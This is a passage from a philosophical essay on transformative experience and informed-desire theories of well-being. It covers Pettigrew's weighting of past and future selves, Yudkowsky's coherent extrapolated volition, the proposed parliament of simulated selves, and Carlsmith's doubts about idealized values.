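### Asking people who have done it

Most of Paul's critics reply that people can learn enough from others to choose sensibly. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, argue that a new experience usually resembles familiar ones, so people partly know what it will be like and can often estimate how desirable they would find it. They also imagine a mystery box where everyone who looks inside has a good experience but no one can describe it. You can reasonably decide to look without any idea of what you will see.

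Pettigrew shows how to use less uniform testimony. He had been trying for years to decide whether to adopt a child. In a simplified example, he imagines that parents fall into three groups. On a scale that measures how much they value being a parent, 30 per cent put it at −12, 60 per cent at 3 and 10 per cent at 10. If he treats these percentages as his own chances, his expected value for becoming a parent is

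0.3 × (−12) + 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = −0.8.

If he assigns remaining childless a value of zero, he should decide against adoption by a narrow margin, even though 70 per cent of parents are glad to be parents. He can decide this without knowing what being a parent is like.

Sarah Moss objects that these figures may not apply to him, because he belongs to many smaller groups, such as adoptive parents or anxious people, and parents in those groups may feel differently. Pettigrew answers that he can include this uncertainty in his estimate, as a doctor does when a patient differs from the people in a drug trial. This seems right, and people handle most important decisions this way.

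Paul objects that someone who decides from statistics gives up her own perspective and chooses inauthentically. Pettigrew replies that he consults other parents because their experience is evidence about his own values, which is unlike adopting a moral view because most people hold it. His reply is convincing on this point, but many people seem to share Paul's unease. The Stanford entry describes a study by Oktar and Lombrozo (2022), who gave people stories in which careful deliberation favoured one option and intuition another, such as a choice between two romantic partners. When people thought a choice involved authenticity, they tended to favour intuition. This is evidence about how people like to choose, but it doesn't show that they choose better that way.

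Researchers have struggled to test Paul's claims more directly, because they can't assign volunteers to become parents or go to war. The entry on transformative experience in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science mentions psychedelic drugs as an exception, since researchers have given them under controlled conditions and recorded changes in both what people understand and what they care about. The entry lists several open questions, including whether a change in knowledge has to come before a change in values, and whether people who go through such an experience stop understanding what life was like before it. If they do, that would also be a problem for Sobel's amnesia model, in which the informed self has to remember each life as it seemed at the time.

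Even very good testimony deals with only half of Paul's problem. If every vampire reports being delighted, you have strong evidence that you would be too. But you may suspect, as Paul does, that Dracula's bite has distorted their desires. You already believe the vampires are happy, so more interviews won't help you decide how much your satisfaction as a vampire should count when you now find that way of life revolting.

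### Adding up the selves

Pettigrew's answer is to treat a person's past, present and future selves as members of a group and have the present self decide on behalf of them all. For each way that things might turn out, she takes a weighted average of how much her selves would value it. She then multiplies that average by the probability of that outcome and adds up the results. In symbols, the value of an option *a* is

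*V*(*a*) = Σₛ *P*(*s* given *a*) × [α₁*U*₁(*s*) + α₂*U*₂(*s*) + … + αₙ*U*ₙ(*s*)].

Here *s* is a possible course of events, including any changes in her values, and *P* is her present self's probability that *s* will happen if she chooses *a*. *U*₁(*s*) is how much her first self values *s*, *U*₂(*s*) is how much her second self does, and so on. The weights α₁ to αₙ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and they can differ between courses of events.

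Pettigrew averages the selves' values but not their beliefs. Beliefs are meant to be true, so the present self can treat her other selves' beliefs as evidence and adjust her own probabilities. She can't treat their values as evidence unless one set of values is objectively correct, which Pettigrew doesn't assume.

For example, a surgeon can stay in the city (A) or move to a farming village (B). She is sure how each choice would turn out, so she can leave out probabilities, and for simplicity she ignores her past selves. At present she rates A at 10 and B at 4. If she stays, she will tire of surgery and come to rate A at 2. If she moves, she will come to love the village and rate B at 9.

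| | Staying in the city (A) | Moving to the village (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Present self's rating | 10 | 4 |
| Rating by the self who lives that life | 2 | 9 |
| Total with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Total with weights of 0.7 (present) and 0.3 (later) | 7.6 | 5.5 |

With equal weights she should move, and with 0.7 on her present self and 0.3 on her later selves she should stay. The threshold is a present weight of 7/13, or about 0.54, so a slight bias towards the present can be enough to keep her in the city. If she gave her later selves all the weight, the village would score 9 and the city 2, which is the comparison Bykvist would make. But he is asking which life is better for her, while Pettigrew is asking which choice is rational, so someone could accept both answers.

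Like Bykvist, Pettigrew ignores what the villager would think of surgery. He defends this with an example about two menus. On the first, you take a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and then you eat the sorbet. On the second, you take a pill that makes you hate both, but the ice cream slightly less, and then you eat the ice cream. You will prefer the ice cream to the sorbet whichever menu you choose, but you should obviously choose the first, because you will love what you eat.

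A theorist who thinks the same informed judge should compare both lives may want the villager's opinion of surgery anyway. If the villager also rated surgery at 2, the totals in the table would be the same. But if she remembered it more fondly and rated it at 6, equal weights would favour the city by 8 to 6.5. So the theorist has to decide which selves may judge which lives before calculating the totals.

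### Putting two selves on one scale

The example assumes that the surgeon's 4 and the villager's 9 measure the same thing. Decision theorists usually measure how much someone values an outcome by the risks she would take to get it. They assign any two numbers to her best and worst outcomes, as long as the best gets the higher one. If she is indifferent between a third outcome and an even chance of the best or the worst, they give the third outcome the number halfway between those two. This fixes the relative distances between her values but not the zero point or the size of the units, which also differ between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

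The zero point alone can change the result. If we lower all of the villager's numbers by 2, her preferences and the risks she would take stay the same, but her rating of the village falls from 9 to 7. With equal weights, the village now scores (4 + 7) ÷ 2, or 5.5, and the city wins with 6. This happens because the villager exists only if the surgeon moves, so her numbers count only toward the village's score. If the same two selves rated both options, lowering one self's numbers would lower both totals equally and wouldn't change the result.

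One remedy is to give each self's worst outcome the value 0 and her best outcome the value 1. Pettigrew rejects this because it wrongly implies that a person can make other things more valuable to himself just by imagining something horrible. In his example, Michael keeps imaging worse and worse tortures. Each new torture becomes his worst outcome and takes the value 0, which raises the value of everything else, including a lemon ice cream.

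Pettigrew instead relies on people's ability to compare changes in how much they value things. The villager might judge that she values village life more than she used to, and that the increase is as large as her earlier preference for surgery over general practice. Two suitable judgments of this kind are enough to put both selves' values on one scale.

People seem able to make rough judgments like this about small changes. It is harder after a change that affects nearly everything a person cares about, because the villager has to remember how strongly she felt as a surgeon. The comparison is harder still for the surgeon, who has to make it before she has become the villager. According to the Stanford entry, research on how disabled people judge their own welfare suggests that such comparisons are difficult.

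Learning more about the two lives would not remove the difficulty, because a complete record of what each self would choose, including every gamble she would accept, fits the original scale and the lowered one equally well. A fully informed self who remembered both lives could compare them, but she would be a third self with her own values, and the theorist would have to place her ratings on the common scale too.

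### Choosing the weights

Even with a common scale, the surgeon needs a reason for her choice of weights, whether they are equal or 0.7 and 0.3. Pettigrew finds few rational limits on this choice, but he suggests some considerations, mostly about how closely her present self is connected to the others. She might give more weight to selves who share her memories and beliefs, or to those who share her values.

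Pettigrew illustrates the second idea with Fernando, who wants to make a binding commitment to give a tenth of his pension to charity. Fernando knows that when he retires he will want the money to go to his children. With fixed weights, a retired self who cared about this strongly enough could override his present preference. Pettigrew avoids this by giving a future self less weight the further its values are from Fernando's present ones.

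This protects Fernando, and would protect someone from a future self who was an enthusiastic vampire. But it also reduces the villager's influence because village life has changed her, even though she is the only one who knows that life first-hand. Mill would have given her opinion more weight because of that knowledge. The surgeon will probably move if she weights her selves by what they know, and will probably stay if she weights them by how much they resemble her.

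According to the Stanford entry, Paul also objects that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves like other people. A committee chair can reasonably ask how many votes each member should have, but someone deciding whether to become a parent may feel that she is choosing who to be, and that her future self as a parent has no vote until she has chosen. Pettigrew could reply that she still has to decide how much her future happiness matters to her, however she describes the choice. That seems true, but she could know exactly how happy she would be and still be unsure how much that happiness should count.

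## Coherent extrapolated volition and the test of Sobel's objections, 2004 to 2013

Someone who acts on another person's behalf, and knows more than she does, also has to decide when to follow her present wishes and when to follow the ones she would have if she knew more. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) considered an extreme case, an artificial intelligence far more capable than any human being. He was then at the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, working on how to make such a machine safe. He proposed that it should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, so far as their wishes would then agree, and he called this coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. The paper describes this goal but not how to build a machine that pursues it, which he considered much harder.

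### Fred and the two boxes

Fred wants a diamond and knows that one of two boxes contains one. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition is to have box B. A helper who knew where the diamond was and handed over box A would do what Fred asked without helping him.

Yudkowsky offers four explanations of why giving Fred box A would not help him. The first is about his happiness, since he will be disappointed when he opens the box. The second is about his later preferences, since he will wish he had chosen box B. The third is that he wanted the box with the diamond and asked for A only because he guessed the diamond was there, which a simple desire theorist like Murphy could also say. The fourth appeals to an informed desire, since he would have asked for B if he had known where the diamond was. All four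 favour box B, so the case gives no reason to prefer one of them, but Yudkowsky builds his proposal mainly on the fourth.

A friend who hands over the wrong box does little harm, but if a very powerful AI carried out a mistaken instruction quickly and on a large scale, there might be nobody left to correct the mistake. Yudkowsky compares such an AI to a genie that grants wishes, and advises anyone who finds a genie to lock it away unless it pays attention to their volition as well as their decisions.

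He also rejects giving the AI a short list of moral principles. People care about hundreds of things, so a list of ten would leave most of them out, and an AI following it might keep everyone safe at the cost of their liberty. The programmers might also be wrong about those ten.

Some questions would require Fred to learn much more than what is in a box. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred comes from a remote island where nobody has heard of AI, and asks what code Fred would want a safe AI to have. Fred would need years of education and would have to answer moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask. Small accidents during that education might lead him to write quite different programs. Yudkowsky wonders whether today's Fred would recognise any of these educated Freds, which is close to Rosati's question about the informed self. But he thinks today's Fred already has some relevant wishes. For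 example, Fred would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips, even if he has never heard of paperclips or the solar system.

### More knowledge, more arguments, more self-knowledge

Yudkowsky's own formula is that CEV is what we would wish if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. A later statement of the proposal, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, lists three main ways to extrapolate one person. (Arbital was an online reference site that covered AI alignment.)

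The simplest way to extrapolate a person's volition is to give the person more knowledge, as when Fred learns which box holds the diamond he wants. Another is to let him consider more arguments. Suppose Fred wants the diamond to pay for a feud with a rival family. A long talk about what revenge does to societies might persuade him to give up the feud, and then he might want the diamond less.

The remaining way is to give him more knowledge of himself and perhaps more self-control. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is to protect other people. An AI that can inspect Fred's mind finds that his real motive is hatred of Steve. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified that he had ever considered the murder. Yudkowsky therefore doesn't count the murder as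 part of Fred's volition.

Reducing Fred's hatred changes his character in a way that showing him the contents of a box does not. Noggle objected that a theorist has no neutral way to choose which traits an informed self should have. Yudkowsky answers by starting with the person's own view of what would be an improvement. He says it makes no sense to ask what Fred would mean by "wiser" if he were wiser, because nobody could begin the calculation. The AI has to start with Fred's present idea of wisdom, work out what he would think after becoming wiser in that sense, and then repeat this with his new idea of wisdom.

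Yudkowsky also wants the AI to count only the desires a person would want it to count. This resembles Rosati's two-tier requirement and has a similar weakness, because people can have strange ideas about the conditions in which they judge best, as Sarch's believer in fasting does.

The first of the three changes introduces full information. In 2004 Yudkowsky set no limit on what people would know. He described the ideal as adding new knowledge to a person's mind, having her think for a year, and seeing what her opinion would be after fifty years of growing up. In Arbital's version, people know everything the AI knows, think as fast as it does and consider all the arguments. This is at least as demanding as Railton's account.

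It is less clear whether these people have first-hand knowledge. Fifty years of growing up would presumably include a lot of experience. But Arbital describes the added knowledge as "declarative facts and expected outcomes", and Mary could have plenty of both without leaving her black-and-white room. An AI could give a childless woman every fact about parenthood without giving her the first-hand knowledge that Sobel and Paul think she most needs.

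### Distance, muddle and spread

Yudkowsky uses three terms to describe how far the AI can rely on an extrapolation, although he calls them provisional.

*Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now, and how firm the steps leading to it are. At a short distance, she would readily agree with the wish once someone explained it; at a medium distance, she would need a long education before it seemed obvious; and at a long distance, she would find it incomprehensible. Fred's wish for box B is at a short distance, and Yudkowsky puts his horror at the murder at a medium one.

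*Muddle* is self-contradiction. For example, if someone got a banana tomorrow, he might not want it, but if he didn't get one, he might complain that he wanted one. Bykvist's man who would rather be single if he married, and married if he stayed single, is muddled in the same way.

*Spread* is unpredictability. An AI might be able to predict only a 30 per cent chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow, because the answer depends on chance, on facts the AI doesn't have, or on a calculation too long to finish.

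An AI can use spread to handle order dependence. If Fred would become a monk after learning the facts in one order and a soldier after learning them in another, a theorist who defines his good by his informed desires has to explain which set of desires counts. Railton could only hope that the order made no difference. An AI can work out both results, record that they conflict, and avoid doing anything that only one of the two Freds would welcome.

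Yudkowsky limits what the AI may do on behalf of a person's distant extrapolated self. In general, he wants that self to have more power to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose the selves we would become after a very long extrapolation have an 80 per cent chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't now understand. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

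This is a sensible rule for someone who has to act on uncertain predictions, and it responds to Rosati's worry by giving less say to a self that has changed beyond recognition. It would make little sense in a definition of a person's good. If closer friendships would be good for the tactless woman, they are no less good for her because she would need years of education to see it. Yudkowsky was not firmly attached to the rule, and later in the same paper he says that his rules about how much agreement the AI needs might not belong in its first instructions.

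### When people would not agree

In a remark that appears in LessWrong's *coherent extrapolated volition* entry, Yudkowsky says that "coherent" means the AI should act only on the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that agree. In Arbital's example, if nearly everyone would want the AI to prevent their destruction, but people would still disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the destruction and leave the toppings alone.

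The AI would consider how strong and clear preferences are, not only how many people hold them. Yudkowsky says that a weak and muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10 per cent. If spread and muddle are too great, the AI should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess. He accepts that humanity might not want anything in this sense. He would let the programmers change how far they extrapolate and try a second order of calculation if the first produced no agreement, but not search through every order until one worked. Even two tries carry some risk, because the order that produces agreement may not be the one that represents people best.

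Yudkowsky wanted the AI to extrapolate everyone together partly because he feared that giving each person her own extrapolated wish would make the programmers' rules about individuals permanent. He also gave the example of a six-month-old baby, who has no wish to become an adult. An AI that extrapolated only the baby's mind might turn it into an extremely capable infant. Any full-information account of a child's good has this difficulty. The obvious solution, giving the child a normal upbringing before consulting it, comes from adults rather than from the child.

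Yudkowsky intended CEV as an "initial dynamic", a first procedure for asking what people would want in its place, and not as a permanent way to run the world. He guessed that humanity would want it to provide only "emergency first aid" and leave people to decide their own future. For that purpose, the AI might need to know little more than that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree to something. It would not have to rank all the lives open to each person, which Rawls assumed people could do for themselves.

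### What the extrapolation is evidence of

Muehlhauser and crazy88 wrote their 2013 essay to find out whether Sobel's objections threaten coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). To learn what humanity would agree on, an AI might first have to work out what each person would want. They call this individual extrapolation Personal CEV, and it seems to closely resemble consulting a person's fully informed self.

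They distinguish extrapolating a person from idealizing her. An idealized person has certain perfections, such as infinite speed of thought, and the theorist doesn't have to explain how she got them. An extrapolated person is who someone would become if she started as she is and went through particular changes or experiences, and she may be far from ideal. CEV relies on extrapolation, as do some ideal advisor theories.

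Extrapolation seems the better choice for an AI because it can stop well short of full information, and each step connects the result to the actual person. That connection doesn't fully answer Rosati's objection, since Noggle could also have become a neo-Nazi by a series of steps. Extrapolation also allows many different results, because two people who start out the same can end up very different after different experiences.

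Their main defence is that the AI would use extrapolation to find out what people value, not to define it, so the extrapolation only needs to be accurate enough for the AI to choose a good successor. If the AI could not tell whether the surgeon would prefer the city or the farming village, it could keep both open to her. This defence does not depend on finding one exact answer, and for most practical purposes it is a good reply to Sobel.

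But evidence has to be evidence of something. Someone who thinks that pleasure is the only good could treat a person's extrapolated wishes as evidence of what would please her. On Yudkowsky's theory, by contrast, the result of the full extrapolation is what makes an answer correct, and the AI's rough calculation is only evidence of that result. According to Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, when people ask what is right, they are asking what they would conclude after the extrapolation. This is a theory of what is right, not of well-being, but the page counts Harsanyi's and Railton's theories among its closest relatives. Treating the AI's calculation as evidence allows for mistakes about the full result, but it doesn't help if, as Sobel argued, there is no such result.

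Arbital compares the extrapolation to counting. If you knew everything a superintelligence knew, you could say how many grains of sand were on a beach, but your answer would not determine the number. Similarly, people may be trying to work out what is right and making mistakes, like a child who miscounts. The comparison shows how someone can be wrong about a question she has set herself. But we can check a count of sand against the beach, and we have nothing similar to check against when two extrapolations of the same person disagree about whether she should enter a convent.

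In 2004 Yudkowsky said that humanity's CEV would have no moral authority and that he would have no obligation to adopt its opinions. But he also thought it silly to argue with one's own extrapolated volition, which suggests he gave the individual version more authority.

### A parliament of selves

Muehlhauser and crazy88 think all four of Sobel's objections would apply to a simple version of Personal CEV. The AI would face too many voices, and it would apparently need the amnesia model, with its unreliable memories and risk of insanity. The extrapolated self might also think the actual person would be better off dead.

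To avoid these problems, they suggest that the AI simulate many versions of the person, starting from different ages and following different paths, and then appoint some of them to a parliament, where they would vote and make trades. One member might have spent forty years in the village, while another spent forty years as a surgeon. Each would know some lives from the inside, but none would have to know them all.

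The idea comes from Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, who proposed a parliament for people unsure which moral theory is true. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a collaborative discussion on LessWrong, reproduces Bostrom's summary. Each theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability, and they bargain before voting. The option with the most votes always wins, but the delegates act as if an option with 30 per cent of the votes had a 30 per cent chance of winning, which gives minorities something to bargain with. Someone who was 90 per cent confident in egoism and 10 per cent confident in utilitarianism might live mostly for himself but give some of his income to charity. Bostrom says the model is far from complete, partly because it has no rule for setting the agenda.

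Muehlhauser and crazy88 claim that a parliament of selves avoids three of the four objections. Voting and trading combine the many voices into one decision, and since nobody undergoes amnesia, the objections about recovered memories and insanity don't apply. They concede that the fourth objection probably still applies, because members who have lived on a superhuman level might still despise ordinary life.

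They also admit that if Sobel is right that some lives have to be lived to be judged, no member will be able to compare her life with all the others, and she may over- or undervalue parts of it. They think this might be fatal to a definition of a person's good. An AI's estimate of that good could still work, in their view, if the members together know enough to produce a good outcome.

The drawback could be serious. Suppose a parliament has one member from each of ten lives, and each prefers the life she knows. None of them would be a competent judge by Mill's standard, and every life would get one vote. If the AI appointed three nuns and one trader, convent life would win, but only because the AI had appointed more nuns.

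The AI could do better by appointing people who had lived two of the lives, such as a nun who left the convent and became a trader. This would reintroduce a little of the serial model's problem, because she could never know trading as someone who had not been a nun. But the AI could also appoint a trader who became a nun. If both preferred the convent, the order of the lives probably wouldn't matter much. If they disagreed, the AI would know that the order mattered. A single informed self could not make this comparison, because it would have sampled the lives in only one order.

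The AI would also have to choose members carefully. Muehlhauser and crazy88 point out that if most of a person's possible lives would drive her insane, choosing members at random could lead to "a vote by the mad".

### Why should a person's selves vote?

One reader of the essay asked why a parliament should settle conflicts within a person if it doesn't settle them between people. Most people don't think a policy is best for everyone just because it won a vote, even when they accept that the government should carry it out.

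Elections are also meant to treat voters fairly. The result affects each voter's life, so she can reasonably complain if nobody counts her vote. Most members of a parliament of selves have no such complaint. If the surgeon stays in the city, the contented villager she might have become never exists and loses nothing. The parliament is therefore justified only if its answers are accurate.

Voting can improve accuracy when there is a fact to discover. If 101 people each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But the members of a parliament of selves all began as the same person, so they may share many of her mistakes. They may also disagree because they want different things, in which case the vote shows only what most of them want.

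Majority voting can also fail to reflect how much the delegates care. A participant in the *Polymath-style attack* discussion imagines an option that is vastly worse than its alternative under one theory and very slightly better under another. If the second theory is a little more probable, the option wins. Delegates normally avoid this by giving way on issues that matter less to them, but if there is only one decision, they have nothing to trade. Choosing between whole lives may be such a decision. The delegates could split it into smaller choices about work, home and company, but a nun would get little of convent life by winning only the vote on company.

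The obvious remedy is to count the strength of each member's preference, but that would require the common scale that Pettigrew tried to construct for a person's past and future selves. Without such a scale, the parliament may also rank lives in a circle. For example, three members might rank the lives as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Convent | Village | City |
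| Member 2 | Village | City | Convent |
| Member 3 | City | Convent | Village |

A majority prefers the convent to the village, the village to the city, and the city to the convent, although each member's preferences are consistent. Voters in an ordinary election can have the same problem, and the fact that these three were once the same woman does not help solve it.

The bargaining could also give too much power to a member who wanted something the others considered disastrous. In a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing this problem for parliaments of people. Suppose the members expect that, if they can't agree, a lottery will put one of them in charge. One member in a hundred would use this power to do something that the other 99 consider 100 times as bad as their best outcome is good. Their expected value from the lottery is then at most

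0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

They would be better off giving up everything they had hoped for, an outcome they value at zero, than taking part in the lottery. A self that thought the actual person should die might have similar bargaining power, even if it sincerely wanted the best for her. A parliament could then strengthen Sobel's fourth objection.

### How Yudkowsky answered

In the discussion below Muehlhauser and crazy88's essay, Yudkowsky replied that he had planned for many voices from the beginning, since the 2004 paper proposed calculating a spread of results. He considered the parliament the best way so far to combine them.

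He blamed the informed self's contempt for ordinary life on a habit psychologists have found in ordinary people, who judge outcomes as gains or losses from where they now stand and feel losses about twice as strongly as gains. An informed self with this habit would see ordinary life as an enormous loss. But the habit can lead to circular preferences, so an AI would have to remove it anyway to get consistent advice. The AI could then give the extrapolated self an accurate model of the actual person, so that this self would know how much joy a small improvement would bring her.

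The remedy is good, but the diagnosis seems incomplete. Suppose the informed self rates its own condition at 100, ordinary life at 40 and death at zero. If losses feel twice as large as they are, ordinary life is a loss of 60 that feels like 120, and death is a loss of 100 that feels like 200, so the informed self would still prefer ordinary life. It would choose death only if it thought of death as neutral, perhaps because nobody would be left to feel the loss. Another reader suggested that an informed self that thinks so little of ordinary life should recommend improving the person instead of killing her. That would be better, though she might not want to become superhuman.

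### The heroin addict's opinion

Yudkowsky's reply to the amnesia objections is more fundamental, because he doubts that living a life is always the best way to judge it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think taking it was a wonderful idea, but he doesn't want an AI to treat the strength of that future craving as a reason to give him the drug.

He suggests that the AI should instead work out how his present values would judge each experience he might have. His present values include some concern for whether he gets what he will later want, so the addict's wishes count for something. But the AI should not weigh them as heavily as the addict does. The extrapolated self would know that the addict craves heroin but would not share the craving.

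On this approach, nobody has to sample the lives and then forget them. The AI could predict what each of ten first kisses would be like for someone who had never been kissed, and no prediction would spoil the others. Yudkowsky admits that, rather than solving Sobel's problem, this turns it into the problem of how to construct a self that cares about its possible future selves in the right way without taking on their impulses.

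Arbital's moral theory includes a similar safeguard. Taking a pill that made you think murder was right would not make murder right, because what is right depends on your mind as it actually is. For the same reason, an AI should not be able to change what is good for someone by changing what she wants.

Heroin is a favourable example, though. Many addicts wish they didn't want the drug, and addiction frustrates many of their other desires, so Lewis and Heathwood could also explain why heroin is bad for them. Parenthood is a harder case. A woman who now cares mainly about her career may learn that if she had a child, she would give up almost anything for it. Like a craving for heroin, this attachment would be overpowering and would change her priorities, so she needs some way to treat the two differently.

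Her present values may provide one. She may like the idea of becoming someone who loves a child and hate the idea of becoming an addict. An AI could tell her a great deal about how strong the love would be, such as that she would almost certainly turn down any job that kept her from the child. But she would be judging this love without having felt it. Yudkowsky's approach therefore avoids Sobel's argument by dropping the requirement of first-hand knowledge, much as Tupa did when he allowed an informed self to judge lives from reports.

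For many choices, relying on a person's present values has little downside. A man who has never tried pineapple already wants to eat things he enjoys, so an AI that correctly predicts he will love pineapple can recommend it. The downside is greater when an experience would change the values by which someone judges it. If a man despises opera and has no wish to become an opera lover, the AI won't recommend that he learn about it, even if he would later be very glad he had. Relying on his present values keeps him from becoming an addict, but also from coming to love opera. Noggle accepted the same tradeoff when he refused to let correction change a person's deepest concerns.

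An AI might lessen this drawback by improving the man's present values before using them, as Yudkowsky's 2004 ideal of fifty years of growing up would do. But the AI would then have to choose what happened to him in those years, and he might come to love opera only if someone took him to hear it.

Yudkowsky also has a moral reason for not giving the extrapolated self first-hand knowledge. He wants the AI's models of possible lives to be abstract, because a detailed enough simulation of a person might itself be a person. Muehlhauser and crazy88 have the same concern about the members of their parliament. In 2004 Yudkowsky had warned that avoiding conscious simulations might make the AI's predictions about individuals less accurate, or bias them. In 2013 he still didn't know how a non-conscious self could properly value conscious experience, and he compared the task to modelling how things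 get wet without modelling water. So even if one mind could know every life from the inside, giving it that knowledge might require an AI to make someone live through thirty years of untreated migraine.

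## What extrapolated people should be taken to know, 2012 to 2026

Yudkowsky wanted an AI to act on what people would want if they knew more, but "more" could mean one fact about a box or everything there is to know. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) considers what someone who knew everything would be like. He had been inclined to accept that what is valuable, relative to a person, is whatever she would value after some process of idealization, but he explains why he came to doubt that any such process could settle what is valuable. The essay is about value in general, but most of its arguments also apply to well-being.

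### A brain the size of a galaxy

Carlsmith thinks a fully informed version of a person would be more like a god than an ordinary person, with a memory and powers of thought far beyond any human's. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy and calls it galaxy Joe. Other philosophers often write as if an ordinary person could become fully informed with a few modest changes.

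Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of light bouncing between microscopic mirrors, which compute something the actual Joe has no concept for. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness, compares it to abstract jazz, and admits that it probably isn't conscious. The actual Joe could instead create a world of happy puppies, whose appeal he can at least see, but Galaxy Joe tells him this would be a terrible mistake.

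People sometimes take advice they don't understand. A beginner at chess may trust a grandmaster's move without seeing the point, because the grandmaster wins. But nobody can check galaxy Joe's values by their results, since on the theory his approval is what makes the mirrors valuable. Yudkowsky's rule about distant selves would probably stop an AI from filling the universe with mirrors because galaxy Joe approved, but the actual Joe can't use it to work out whether the puppies would be a mistake.

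Carlsmith also asks what a dog or an ant would value if it had full information. Someone deciding whether to put down a sick dog would hardly consult a fully informed former dog, so he wonders why a fully informed former human should have more authority over a human. He calls this a hazy worry. One answer is that people, unlike dogs, wonder whether their values are mistaken and would like to know more. That seems right, but most people who want to know more have less than full information in mind.

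Full information might also produce many different galaxy Joes, because values depend on accidents. In Carlsmith's example, you meet Suzy, who loves the Stoics and is about to start a medical residency in Delaware. You move there with her, read Seneca and start spending time with her libertarian friends. If you had met someone else first, you might care about quite different things. Carlsmith suspects that the order of your experiences could still affect your values even if every version of you eventually read all the same books.

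His remaining doubt about full information comes from Hume. If what you know now doesn't settle which of two conflicting basic values to give up, it is hard to see how more facts could. Galaxy Joe would know exactly what would follow from favouring loyalty over honesty, but he would still have to choose between them.

### The novel that makes people selfish

Some information may change people's values without showing them anything they had missed. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. He thinks of himself as an altruist and learns that the novel would convert him too. A fully informed version of him would have read it. That version would think the novel had opened his eyes, but Carlsmith now suspects that it would brainwash him.

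One test is whether the persuasion would have worked regardless of its content. If a pattern of pixels could convince you of anything, you shouldn't trust what it convinces you of. But most people who love their home town would have loved a different town if they had grown up there, and few think this discredits the feeling. The test also wouldn't rule out the novel, which might convert people only because of its content.

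Someone who believed altruism was objectively correct could say that the novel led its readers away from the truth. A subjectivist can't say this, because on their view there is no right answer until they have decided whether idealization includes reading the novel.

### Who decides how to idealize a person

Carlsmith finds several difficulties with letting each person's own attitudes decide what their extrapolated self should be taken to know. This is the natural suggestion, and Yudkowsky followed it when he started from Fred's present idea of wisdom.

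People may disagree with themselves about how to reach good decisions, just as they do about what to do. Telling them to use the procedure they favour is then like telling a committee divided over voting rules to vote on the matter by the best rule. The suggestion also gives desires about procedures a priority they may not deserve. If a woman wants her co-worker to fail but wishes she didn't want this, it isn't obvious that the second desire should take precedence just because it is about the first. People can also be mistaken about procedures. Someone might prefer, for example, to settle her beliefs early and never reconsider them.

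Saying that such a person would choose a better procedure if she were idealized presupposes a way to idealize her, which is what the theorist was looking for. Requiring only that whoever comes out of a procedure approve of it is much too weak a test. A person brainwashed into wanting nothing but paperclips might well approve of the brainwashing because it led her to value them.

A compromise would start with actual attitudes and add some checking. For example, ten copies of Carlsmith could think for a thousand years while ten more checked each step. Carlsmith sees no reason for the theorist to stop at ten copies, a thousand years, or one round of checking. This is mainly a problem for the constitutive use of idealization, since a different stopping point might make different things valuable.

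### What a person's possible selves might agree on

Carlsmith partly answers his own worries. Many different procedures might produce similar results. Even if they didn't, very few of his possible idealized selves would devote themselves to eating bricks or maximizing the amount of helium, so he can reasonably conclude that spending his life on either would be a mistake. His selves could also be unsure which voting rule to use and still unanimously reject one under which everyone loses horribly.

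This reply is fairly strong for anyone who wants to know what to avoid, but it helps much less with choices on which thoughtful people differ, such as whether to enter a convent. Some people hope for agreement even there. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) discusses a story in which religious fundamentalists and an atheist accept each other's arguments and stop trying to impose their morality on one another, in effect discovering that they have the same extrapolated volition. The paper treats this way of framing the problem as not very useful. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats coherent extrapolated volition as a forerunner of its own approach to human flourishing, but doesn't assume that flourishing can be extrapolated to one coherent endpoint.

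One could still bet on agreement, since looking for it would lose nothing if there were none. A reader of Carlsmith's essay pointed out that this is a good bet only for people who are unsure what they value. Someone with firm convictions could lose something she thinks worth fighting for by deferring to a procedure whose result was arbitrary.

Carlsmith concludes that idealized selves can advise people but can't bind them. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealized self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replies that the friend can reject such a self, even if every procedure leads to it. He compares his idealized selves to explorers whom he trusts near home but trusts less the further they go. This attitude seems reasonable for a person, but it abandons the constitutive use of idealization. It also leaves an AI designer with a practical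 problem, because an AI that predicts a person's informed wishes has to assume that she has some particular amount of information.

### One woman and five kinds of knowledge

Suppose Hannah is nineteen and grew up in a closed religious community. She left school at fourteen and believes that God dictated the community's holy book to its founder. She wants to please God, marry a neighbour and have healthy children. The elders have taught her that doctors do more harm than good and that people who leave are miserable. She doesn't know that the founder copied most of the book from an old novel, or that a hospital twenty miles away trains nurses.

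An AI trying to help Hannah might ask whether she would want to stay if she knew more. The answer could depend on which of the following kinds of knowledge the AI imagines her having.

| What the AI gives her | What she would know | What she would still lack |
|---|---|---|
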